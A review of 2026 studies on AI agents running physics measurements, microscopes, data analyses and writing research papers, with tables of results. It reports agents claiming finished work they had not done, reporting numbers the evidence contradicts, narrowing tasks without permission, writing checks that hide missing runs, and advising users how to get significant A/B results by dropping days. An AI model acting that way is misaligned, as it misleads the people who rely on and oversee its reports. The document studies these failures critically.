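*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent that measures tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. The agent, also called HERA, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with added tools for controlling the instruments. Its knowledge base, called the corpus, held 29 measurement recipes, along with worked examples, papers and analysis software. An Anthropic grant supported the work, and every live session used Anthropic's models. The researchers state that the company had no role in the design or analysis, and they published the session records.

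The agent had to work out how the carbon sheets were stacked in two graphene devices, one with three sheets and one with four. In Bernal stacking, the more stable kind, the sheets alternate between two positions (ABA or ABAB). In rhombohedral stacking, each sheet shifts further in the same direction (ABC or ABCA). Physicists want rhombohedral stacking because it can produce unusual states such as superconductivity, but the sheets can slip into Bernal stacking during fabrication.

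The resistance of such a device oscillates as the magnetic field changes, and the stacking determines the frequencies. Rhombohedral stacking should produce one frequency and Bernal stacking two. To find the frequencies, the agent measures a Landau fan, which is a map of the resistance over a grid of magnetic fields and charge densities. This can take many hours, so the recipe recommends quick checks first to choose the range and spacing of the grid.

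An expert measured both devices beforehand and sealed his verdicts, so neither the agent nor its operator knew them. The researchers also committed in advance to publishing every session. The agent's verdicts (ABA and ABAB) and its confidence ("strong" both times) matched the expert's. But both devices had Bernal stacking, the more stable kind, so an agent that always answered Bernal would have matched too. The records of how the agent reached its verdicts are therefore more informative than its score.

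### Unresolved and absent

On the three-sheet device, the agent's first Landau fan showed a single frequency of about 16 tesla. The oscillations repeat at equal steps of one divided by the field, so their frequency has the units of a field. Rhombohedral stacking should give one frequency, at 18.0 tesla, and Bernal stacking two, at 15.7 and 2.3 tesla. The agent's estimate of the charge density was uncertain by about 10%, so the agent couldn't confidently tell 15.7 tesla from 18.0.

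The agent did not find the 2.3-tesla frequency expected for Bernal stacking, but its sweep covered too narrow a range to pick it out. Between 1.6 and 5 tesla, the slow oscillation completes only 2.3 × (1/1.6 − 1/5) cycles, or about one. The agent recorded the frequency as unresolved rather than absent and looked for other evidence. It measured how quickly the main oscillation faded as the device warmed, which gives the effective mass of the charge carriers. The result was 0.049 electron masses, much closer to the Bernal prediction of 0.060 than to the rhombohedral prediction of 0.11. After the agent gave its verdict, the operator asked for a finer fan that reached lower fields, and the missing frequency appeared.

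The distinction between unresolved and absent comes from the part of the corpus that Gomez and colleagues call rules of evidence. The agent may call a feature absent only if the measurement could have resolved it. It must give every conclusion one of five confidence levels: decisive, strong, weak, consistent-with or uninformative. It must also consider relevant alternative explanations, and it can't rest a claim on words like "suggests" or "indicates". It may answer "cannot tell" if it gives reasons.

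The same rule applies to the build test. With 5 ms of noise, one run of each build can't resolve a 3 ms gain, so an agent that sees no gain would need many more runs to conclude that there was none.

The corpus didn't always produce consistent verdicts. Before freezing it for the trial, the researchers ran three sessions on another three-sheet device, with the same instructions and no changes in between. The conclusions varied between ABA and ABC because the slower Bernal frequency was too low to resolve on that device.

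### Removing the written knowledge

To find out how much the corpus mattered, Gomez and colleagues had two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, measure the four-sheet device both with the full corpus and with only its software tools. The expert then graded each claim from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct) without being told which session it came from. The table also includes the session from the blinded trial.

| | Verdict | Confidence | Active hours | Inferences from data | Decisions on what to measure | Final verdict and its evidence |
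|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, full corpus (trial) | ABAB | strong | 12.9 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5, full corpus (repeat) | ABAB | strong | 14.4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Opus 5, full corpus | ABAB | consistent-with | 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5, tools only | ABAB | strong | 3.9 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Opus 5, tools only | ABCA | moderate | 4.1 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Without the written knowledge, both models planned reasonable measurements, but they took too little data to support their claims and misread more of it than when they had the knowledge. Opus 5 reached the wrong verdict. Fable 5 reached the right one with strong confidence, so checking only the verdict would have counted its session as a success, but the expert judged two of its four lines of evidence wrong.

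Opus 5's mistake began with a feature that no recipe covered. The device has two resistance peaks close to the point where it has no net charge, and all five sessions at first took them for two regions with different charge densities. Without the corpus, Opus 5 mistook one peak for the neutral point. It saw the resistance there rise tenfold in an electric field and ruled out Bernal stacking because it wrongly assumed that a Bernal device would keep conducting well. The sessions with the full corpus based their stacking verdicts on the oscillation frequencies instead. The Fable 5 repeat still misread the peaks in its final report, which is why its verdict scored only 0.43.

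With the full corpus, Opus 5 stopped after 5.5 hours without finishing the measurements recommended in the recipe, and gave no reason. Its verdict was right, but its confidence was lower than the expert's. The operator then asked for a finer fan, which took 4.6 hours and raised the agent's confidence to the expert's level. The software agents that stopped early usually claimed to have finished, whereas here readers could at least tell from the lower confidence that the evidence was limited.

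The grades depend heavily on who gave them. A second expert graded a sample of the claims, and the two experts gave the same grade to 65% of the 145 that both graded. The researchers had predicted at least 70%. The experts' agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Under the second expert's grades, every session with the full corpus still scored higher than both sessions without it, but the smallest margin was 0.002 (0.804 against 0.802). The first expert had also helped to write the recipes and had supplied the sealed verdicts, so his grades may favour sessions that worked the way he would.

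The wrong verdict came from a single session, and each model had only one tools-only session. The researchers also removed the recipes, examples, papers and rules of evidence together, so the comparison can't show whether the rules of evidence helped by themselves or whether the agents mainly needed the physics in the recipes.

### Three hundred replays of one decision

Live sessions are too slow to repeat many times, so Gomez and colleagues also replayed a single decision offline. They restored one session's records to the point just before the agent designed its Landau fan, then asked six models to design the fan with either the full corpus or only the tools. A program estimated each design's chance of distinguishing the two kinds of stacking, scoring any fan that would take more than eight hours as zero.

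Of the 300 replays, 239 ended in a fan that the program could score. Every model did better on average with the full corpus, with gains ranging from 0.10 for Fable 5 to 0.81 for GPT-6 Sol and averaging 0.43. The median planned measuring time also fell, from 5.5 hours to 4.4. Fable 5's gain vanished when the time limit was twelve hours. Nearly all of the 61 replays without a fan were with the full corpus, because the models had chosen to do another quick check first. There was still an average gain when those replays were counted as zero.

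Much of the improvement may come from one piece of advice. The oscillations crowd together at low fields, so an evenly spaced set of fields samples them too sparsely there. A fast oscillation can then look like a slow one and be mistaken for the second Bernal frequency. The corpus recommends spacing the readings evenly in one divided by the field, which avoids this problem and tends to earn a higher score. Of the designs made without the corpus, 21 used this spacing, and they averaged 0.97, as good as the designs made with the corpus. The researchers had picked their measures from about twenty candidates by how well they separated the two conditions in earlier replays, though they registered the choice before the main replays. The replays are therefore good evidence that the corpus improves this particular design decision, but they don't test how agents interpret the data afterwards.

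### A search that stopped short

HERA's clearest error was an unsupported negative conclusion. Gomez and colleagues gave it a different device, made of two-sheet graphene and another thin crystal, and asked whether the device superconducts (carries current with no resistance). The expert already knew that it does, but only within a narrow range of settings. Every session used Claude Opus 4.8.

The agent could vary the charge density and the electric field across the sheets. Both depend on the same two control voltages, each with a safe limit, so the agent could sweep only a narrower range of densities at stronger fields. The wide density sweeps recommended in the recipe fitted within these limits only up to a field of 0.60 volts per nanometre. In the second session, the agent stopped its survey at that field, found no setting with zero resistance, and concluded that the device did not superconduct.

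The superconducting region began just beyond that point. After the operator pointed out in one message that the agent hadn't covered the whole accessible range, the agent measured at stronger fields, found the superconductivity at 0.67 volts per nanometre and withdrew its conclusion. Each sweep had been sound, but the agent had wrongly applied the results to settings it had never measured.

The researchers added a line to the recipe telling the agent to cover the whole accessible range before drawing any negative conclusion. In three of the four later sessions, the agent concluded that the device superconducts. In the other, it called the evidence "consistent-with" superconductivity, but the operator ended the session before the agent had measured the effect of temperature. In the last session, the agent ran the measurements itself and reached its conclusion in 12.6 hours without any intervention.

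The rule fixed the error on this device, but an earlier correction had already added the expected location of the superconducting region to the recipe. The researchers didn't test a device that doesn't superconduct, so the sessions don't show how often the agent would falsely report superconductivity. Covering the full range also isn't enough if the readings are too noisy or too far apart to reveal the effect, or if the agent misses most real signals, as GPT-6.1 Sol did under Liu's 5% rule.

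A real effect can lack one of its usual signs. The recipe lists a particular pattern in a magnetic field as evidence for superconductivity, but the pattern appears only if defects happen to form a weak link across the device. Under the recipe, the agent should therefore look for the pattern but not count its absence against superconductivity. In one session, the agent found no such pattern and still correctly concluded that the device superconducts.

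### Leaving a question open

Other laboratory agents have also declined to draw conclusions their data didn't support. Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI*, asked an agent called QUANTA to explain a voltage in a magnetic material. The voltage could come from the way electrons move through the material or from heating. The agent varied the current, temperature and frequency, then tried to separate the two causes by how the voltage from each should change with the material's conductance. But the conductance changed by only a few percent over the temperatures tested, so very different mixtures of the two causes fitted the data almost equally well. The agent reported the cause as inconclusive and listed the further measurements it would need.

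QUANTA also rejects individual readings. When a voltage exceeded the amplifier's range, the software rejected the data and returned a fault, and the agent chose a wider range and measured again. In another test, the agent compared resistance readings at a high and a low current. They differed by 4.2 millionths of an ohm, more than the 3.1 that the recorded uncertainty allowed, so the agent went back to the lower current. It rejected a third setting because the signal was only 6.8 times the noise, below the threshold of 10 that the agent had chosen itself. An agent that sets its own threshold could choose one that its data happen to pass, so a limit written down before the readings would be a stronger check.

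In Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, an agent found no clear frequency peaks in a poor-quality device. It took further readings at two settings, skipped the remaining steps and reported that it had accepted no peak, without claiming that the material lacks the effect. The agent in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) returned no value for 4 of 203 spectra because it couldn't fit them reliably. These demonstrations covered only a few samples or a single campaign, so they show that agents can leave a question open but not how reliably they do so.

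### Microscopes and hidden faults

Early trials on microscopes mostly exposed problems with writing code. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested four models, all now old, on 100 tasks using a real atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. The best model, GPT-4o, completed 65% of the tasks in all three attempts. It wrote faulty code in 21.7% of its attempts and departed from its instructions in 5.7%. An earlier version of the paper, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), describes a case in which GPT-4o made potentially risky movements of the tip when it was instructed only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip.

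Newer models can operate a microscope but still have trouble with faults they can't see. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a scanning tunneling microscope, which maps individual atoms using the current between a surface and a metal tip. The image depends on how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which nobody can observe directly. Operators try to repair a bad tip by tapping it on the surface or applying a voltage pulse, then take another image to see whether this helped. In one run, the first of two identical pulses spoiled the tip and the second sharpened it.

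After a human expert trained them, agents repaired the tip without further help in two runs, each with a different model and tip. The harness took new readings after every action and returned them to the agent, so the agent could check what each action had done before choosing the next. An expert later confirmed both results.

Cheng and colleagues also recorded how the agent handled faults outside its normal experience. In one test, they deliberately bent a tip without telling it. The agent first reported seeing the atomic lattice, but the operator rejected this claim. It later noticed spikes of current over a smooth area, which usually mean that the tip is touching the surface, and proposed that the tip had a second point. It tried every available repair and then stopped, without working out that the tip was bent. The human expert then took over and couldn't get a full image either, so the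 readings may not have contained enough information to identify the fault.

In another run, the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed. The agent's log showed how many steps it had commanded, but not how far the tip had moved. The agent guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and ordered larger movements. It eventually concluded that the number of commanded steps didn't show where the tip was, but it didn't diagnose the jam. The operator then told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, which the agent wasn't allowed to change. Even after that, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent still finished the task, and an expert approved the final image.

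When the prompt mentioned the jam from the start, Claude Opus 5 changed its procedure and succeeded. It made four small moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result of each. GPT-5.4-mini received the same prompt but kept ordering moves of up to 3,000 steps and failed.

An agent can also blame the wrong part of the experiment. With a fresh tip, one agent spent 222 minutes moving around the sample without finding a clean area, then recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample by hand, exposing a new region. The agent succeeded there in 29 minutes with one mild adjustment to the tip, so the tip had probably already been nearly ready.

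Each of these faults occurred in only one or two runs, so the study doesn't show how often agents miss them. But the jam shows why a record of commands is a poor postcondition. In the build test, the log could show that the agent requested the old compiler options even if the compiler didn't use them, so the harness would need to read the options back from the finished build.

### A calibration error in a diamond sensor

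Sometimes the data contain enough information to reveal a hidden fault, but the agent still misses it. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied single defects in diamond, which can serve as magnetic sensors. A defect glows less brightly when microwaves hit it at its resonant frequency. The agent scans a range of frequencies to find this dip in brightness, then sets its microwaves a known amount away from the resonant frequency for the next measurement. If it has the wrong resonant frequency, the signal in that measurement shifts too.

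The agent had a rule in its notes not to treat a successful curve fit as proof that a resonance exists, a sensible precaution against mistaking noise for a dip. But it applied the rule too broadly and stopped using fits to locate the resonance. It used the lowest point in the scan instead, which can be slightly off because the scan samples only certain frequencies. A later scan moved its estimate by 0.6 megahertz, a large change when the deliberate offset was only 1.0 or 1.5 megahertz. The agent didn't consider that a calibration error might remain until a person suggested it.

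Isogawa and colleagues turned this case into a test. They restored the project's files to five points, each just after a measurement, and asked models to analyse the new data. The prompts did not mention calibration. An attempt passed if the model proposed that a calibration error could have shifted the signal. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed 7 of 100 attempts, GPT-5.5 passed 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 16. With the highest effort, these counts rose to 20, 34 and 49. The best result at any setting was 55 out of 100. No attempt at the fourth point passed, although many responses noted that the signal moved with the deliberate offset. All the attempts were based on a single project.

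### Deciding whether a dip is real

More reasoning had the opposite effect when the models had to judge whether a noisy scan contained a resonance at all. Isogawa and colleagues used 96 real scans. The resonance lay within the scanned frequencies in 24 of them and outside in the other 72, which served as null samples. In one condition, the models received the data and the measurement details. In another, they also received facts about the set-up and had to calculate what a real signal should look like before deciding. The table gives the false-positive rates.

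| | No calculation required: low effort | No calculation required: highest effort | Calculation required: low effort | Calculation required: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 53.2% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.9% | 45.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Requiring the calculation removed nearly all the false positives without making the models miss more real resonances. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed none when they had to calculate, and GPT-5.4 missed 3 to 7 of 72, about as many as without the requirement. Giving the models the facts about the set-up accounted for part of the improvement, since it reduced false positives in most cases even when they didn't have to calculate. The models could run code in every condition but often didn't. GPT-5.5 ran code for numerical analysis in 17% to 28% of runs with neither the facts nor the requirement,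 and in more than 90% when it had to calculate.

The calculation works because it gives the agent an expected size to compare the dip with. In this set-up, a full-strength resonance reduces the light by about 22%. A rule that accepted any dip of at least 13.2% would have classified all 96 scans correctly. However, the researchers found this threshold afterwards, and the deepest false dip was 12.7%, so the threshold might not work as well on new scans.

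GPT-5.5 also did well when it received all 96 scans in one prompt, with no labels. It made at most 3 false-positive judgments out of 216 without any facts or calculation, and requiring the calculation gave no consistent benefit. The model could probably tell from the other scans how deep the dips from noise usually were. An agent that judges one reading at a time can't make this comparison unless the harness supplies earlier readings.

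Models also tend to conclude wrongly from plots that an experiment worked. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QCalEval*, tested 18 models on 243 sets of calibration plots, mostly from simulated quantum-computing experiments. The models could usually describe what a plot showed, but they were much worse at deciding whether the experiment had worked. They classified 60.7% of the experiments with poorly chosen settings as behaving as expected. Of all their wrong diagnoses, 85% were predictions of success.

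The models also labeled unreliable curve fits "reliable", at rates from 6% to 74% depending on the model. A check that only tests whether the fitting program returned a curve would pass these fits too.

Labelled examples of successful and failed experiments helped the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6's diagnosis score rose from 60.5 to 89.4 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 71.2 to 89.8. But several models with downloadable weights got worse, including Qwen3.5-9B, which lost 18.4 points. Although these models have since been superseded, the result is a reason to test reference examples with the model that will use them.

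## Records of failed runs and deployed systems

Agents in everyday use leave records, including tool calls, messages, reports and sometimes whole research papers. Unlike the laboratory trials, these records show conditions that nobody designed, such as a user who wants a particular answer or a service that crashes halfway through a run. But they seldom include the true answer, so readers can mistake a wrong verdict on build B for a right one. They also seldom show how many other runs went well, so we can't work out how often agents fail, even from a large collection of failures.

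### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs from two public collections in which teams of agents mostly answered questions or wrote programs. It identifies an origin and a symptom for each run. The origin is the earliest fault whose effects lasted until the end, and the symptom is the step where the team gave its wrong answer or the run ended without an answer. In the build example, the origin might be mistaking processor time for elapsed time in the first log, and the symptom would be the report that accepts B.

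In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median origin of the error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the origins were wrong decisions that the agent made despite having adequate information, 26% were made-up facts or results, and 11% were observations that the agent misread or dropped.

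In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure. No agent acted on this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). In 19 of the 60, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These cases resemble the search experiment, in which agents called a source useless and kept querying it. In the other 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, so no one can tell from the record whether the agent overlooked it or noticed it and wrote nothing.

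An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed their wrong information. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the trouble. For example, in the build test, an agent that wrongly believes B's log is complete could rerun the parser and get the same 80 seconds.

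Some of the failures came from the software around the agents rather than from an agent's decisions. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 failed runs by one system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had labelled the collection attributed 4 of these 25 failures to the coordinating agent, whose request had triggered the crash, and 21 to another agent.

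### What a collection of failures leaves out

The language model Claude annotated the runs in this study. It read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, and no person repeated the work on a sample. In 59% of the 88 runs, the step Claude marked as the origin of the failure was within one step of the point that human labellers had earlier marked as the decisive mistake. The two needn't match exactly, because a decisive mistake can come after the first error. Claude's annotations still call for caution, because when Peng and colleagues had three language models judge the quality-control reports from DMAIC-Bench, the models agreed only moderately with the experts.

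The sample also contains only failures, which limits what we can conclude from the 88%. Suppose agents make an early mistake in 1,000 runs, and evidence against it soon appears in the record each time. If they correct the mistake in 940 runs, and all of those succeed, only 60 failures remain. In a study of those 60, the agents would have ignored the evidence in every run, although they acted on it in 94% of the original 1,000. The finding that no response removed the wrong information has the same limitation, because a response that did remove it would often have saved the run and kept it out of the sample.

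A correction can be hard to find even in a complete record. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that received a corrupted value from a calculator and later used a different value, often the correct one, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy. Anyone counting only the errors that agents said they had noticed would miss these cases.

A record can also make an error look more harmful than it was. Peng and colleagues had experts read the reports from 32 cases in which the agent's actions had broken the procedure. Seventeen reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action. In the other 15, the agent had left out the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

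Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the cases. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault in the other runs lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which the agent would have followed again. These are judgments about old records, since the researchers didn't re-run any agent with the controls in place.

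### An agent for company experiments

Meta has an agent that helps its staff analyse A/B tests. An A/B test is like the build test, except that it compares two versions of a product by showing each to a randomly chosen group of users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe how they built and ran the agent. Staff can question it in a chat or schedule it to work unattended, for example to report on an experiment every morning. People still decide whether to launch the product.

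The model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every number in the tables and figures. The tools reject dates before the experiment started or after it ended, and the agent's instructions require a data-integrity check whenever it fetches results. The agent has to write reports in a fixed template. The software blocks a report until every section has content and every table and figure refers to the output of an analysis tool. If a section is empty, the model gets an error and has to fix the report.

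Reports without a template varied in structure, and their tables diverged from the evidence. Daley and colleagues compared reports written with and without a template for their three most-used kinds of report, and found that the template made matching sections more alike when they repeated the same prompt. This makes it easier to compare daily reports and spot omissions, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate, because an agent can pick the same wrong metric every time.

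When the researchers connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, it had no template to fill in and no analysis output to cite. A language model graded its answers there and marked them correct "meaningfully" less often, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Daley and colleagues call this the clearest evidence that the template and its rules keep the agent reliable. The evidence is suggestive, but the forum questions probably differed from the requests for reports and may have been harder. A stronger test would give the agent the same questions with and without the template.

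The template can't catch everything either. The agent has 97 sets of written instructions and loads the ones that seem relevant to a request. If it doesn't load the right set, it proceeds without those instructions and no error message appears.

In "a number of sessions", the agent also gave bad statistical advice, suggesting ways to reach a significant result, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users had asked for this kind of help. One wanted to know whether any seven-day period was significant, and another asked for a valid reason to remove a date that was preventing a significant result. In controlled experiments, agents also searched for significant results when asked mildly or indirectly, and these sessions show that real users make such requests.

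Removing even one day of data can make a false positive more likely. Suppose an experiment runs for 14 days, the new version has no effect, and the daily results vary independently with the same known amount of noise. A two-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly favour the new version 2.5% of the time. If the agent always drops the new version's worst day and tests the other 13, that rate rises to about 6%. Searching over metrics and time periods as well would raise the rate further, and an agent can run each extra comparison in seconds.

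Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions contained such advice or how many launches depended on it, so the records show that the problem occurs in practice but not how common it is. The company now audits finished sessions for such searches and recommends that teams base launch decisions on metrics and a duration they fixed before the experiment began.

The same agent was good at tracing faults. When asked about a strange metric, it found in ten minutes that the system had counted some data twice on days when the experiment's versions changed. None of its written instructions covered the problem. The researchers estimate that without the agent, the investigation would have stayed open for a day.

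### A clinical analysis, stage by stage

Records of an agent's work are easier to judge when the task already has an accepted answer. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, compared an agent's work with a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The researchers could make this comparison at each stage because the data and the original program were public.

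Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a chat, a coding tool, and a more autonomous mode called Cowork. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In nine more, it wrote an analysis plan from a broad aim and carried it out. In the last nine, it followed a detailed plan from the researchers.

The early stages went well. Reviewers rated the agent's questions 4.2 out of 5 on average for importance, but only 3.0 for novelty. All nine of its plans named the right statistical methods. The 17 analyses that finished gave nearly identical estimates of the median time to each outcome. Most of the serious errors arose when the agent turned a plan into code.

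For one outcome, the published analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the agent worked from its own plans, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794. In at least six of these, the code wrongly excluded eyes exactly on a cut-off. Every repeat in the chat and coding settings made the same error, so comparing those repeats would have wrongly suggested that the number was correct. With the researchers' plan, which stated the cut-offs explicitly, seven of the eight runs that finished included the correct number.

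The agent made a different error even with the detailed plan. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of a formula, along with the reason, but the agent included it in every run that used the plan's data layout. In the published analysis, an eye's rate of reaching good vision rose by 43% for every five additional letters it could read on a chart at the start. In three of the runs with this error, the increase was only 22% to 26%.

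In another run, the agent switched to a different programming language and split the data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. As a result, a measure of how well the model ranked patients rose from 0.749 to 0.867, which looked like an improvement. The agent also reported that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the published finding, and called the result paradoxical. Checking the number of rows would have exposed the error.

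The agent also skipped checks it could do. In the original runs, it never tested whether the data met the assumptions of the statistical model. When the researchers later asked for such tests, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs.

The researchers rated 8 of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory. Seven had minor problems, and two had errors that could mislead a doctor, including a claim that one drug was better when the published study had found no difference.

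This study gives unusually clear evidence of where errors enter, but it covers only one agent and one dataset that people had already cleaned. The published analysis used as the reference also has flaws. The researchers found that it broke one of its own statistical assumptions and didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, so an agent could reproduce it and still be wrong.

### Right answers from faulty methods

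An agent can also get the accepted answer by a method that breaks the rules, which a check of the result alone would miss. In *BuySideFlow* (2026), agents did investment research and were supposed to use only the data available at a given date. Otherwise, a test of whether someone could have predicted prices in March might use figures published in May. The researchers audited 380 runs with a correct result and found that 193 (50.8%) broke these data rules. Of 520 runs with a wrong result, 345 (66.3%) broke them.

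Of the 200 agent programs that automatic checks flagged, 188 contained violations. But the checks found only about a third of the violations, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that an agent had followed the rules.

An October 2026 audit of 220 data-science tasks supports the same conclusion. According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), most of the agents' solutions had at least one fault in their method, even with stronger models or more complex harnesses. One fault was data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model being tested. Solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy, so choosing the solution with the highest reported accuracy could favour faulty ones. SnipVote's summaries of the audit are written by AI models and give no rates, so they support only the general finding.

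*Fail Loudly* (2026) examined DS-STAR, a data-science agent that repeatedly checks its own plans. On 1,054 tasks with known answers, DS-STAR still delivered a plausible wrong result with no sign of failure 405 times (38%).

### Papers written by agents

When an agent writes a research paper, its logs and code can reveal errors that don't appear in the text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each for *Into the Unknown*, a project by Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions. Scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in their fields, mostly their own, and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. The agents received these conditions and had no time limit.

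None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether the code and logs support the paper. In 90, the paper didn't match the code, in 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. Some papers had several of these faults.

| | Integrity questions passed | Papers that passed all of them | Papers that passed at least 90% |
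|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

The total of 114 depends on a strict rule: a paper fails if it fails a single question. It also depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model that came first. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) had a second judge grade a sample of the same papers. The second judge passed twice as many but ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

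Lee and colleagues then read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it had noticed that it hadn't met a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it had reduced the scope of the task without permission.

A check can miss an error if it relies on the code that contains the error. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two problem sizes, but its launch program included them at only one size. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of expected runs from the launch program. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. A check against the original plan would have found them.

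*Beyond fabrication* found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, so a failed integrity check doesn't mean that the agent invented its results. In the build test, the equivalent error would be reporting A's time as B's. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts almost all such errors, so a useful check has to trace each number to the result it describes. The researchers built a checker that does this, and the claims it certified were usually sound. But people could trace most of the claims it couldn't certify, so a missing certificate didn't show that a claim was false.

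It is hard to tell sound work from faulty work without the records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo et al. in which auditors looked for hidden faults in the methods of two automated research systems. The audits were right 53.7% of the time when the auditors had only the paper, and 81.5% when they also had the files from the work. The dataset was balanced, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

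### Nine hundred and thirty-six research agents

The largest set of such records comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad et al., 2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers, shared them on a common server and reviewed one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the results.

The agents sometimes corrected themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the papers came out, making 32 corrections in total. In another case, an agent that edited a journal warned the others about gaps between code and claims. Within two minutes, one agent had checked its own paper, found that its test answers had leaked, and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. These cases show that agents can act on contrary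 evidence, which a collection of failed runs tends to hide. We can't calculate a correction rate from the 32 corrections, because the number of uncorrected wrong claims is unknown.

Agents were also better at finding errors when they ran the code. Reviewers that read only the text caught the fault in 11 of 16 flawed papers, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. In a separate exercise, an agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. The paper's main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones.

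Interpretation of results was weaker. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. The agent that measured graphene devices had a written rule against this mistake. Agents also mistook faults in their equipment for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from a service that was limiting their requests and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

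Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. But Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from human ones. This fits the idea that the process matters as well as the model, though the laboratories may have differed in other ways.

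### Success at monitoring and checking

Some deployment figures include successes as well as failures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs in October, compared with 25% at writing code that serves models to users. Monitoring is similar to the build test because the readings from a training run fluctuate and the agent has to decide whether something is wrong. The 79% is good evidence that agents can do this kind of work in real conditions, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the remaining 21% were missed faults, false alarms or something else.

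Agents have also become much better at finding errors in finished research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with one known error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% figure doesn't account for false alarms, which the researchers measured with an older model.

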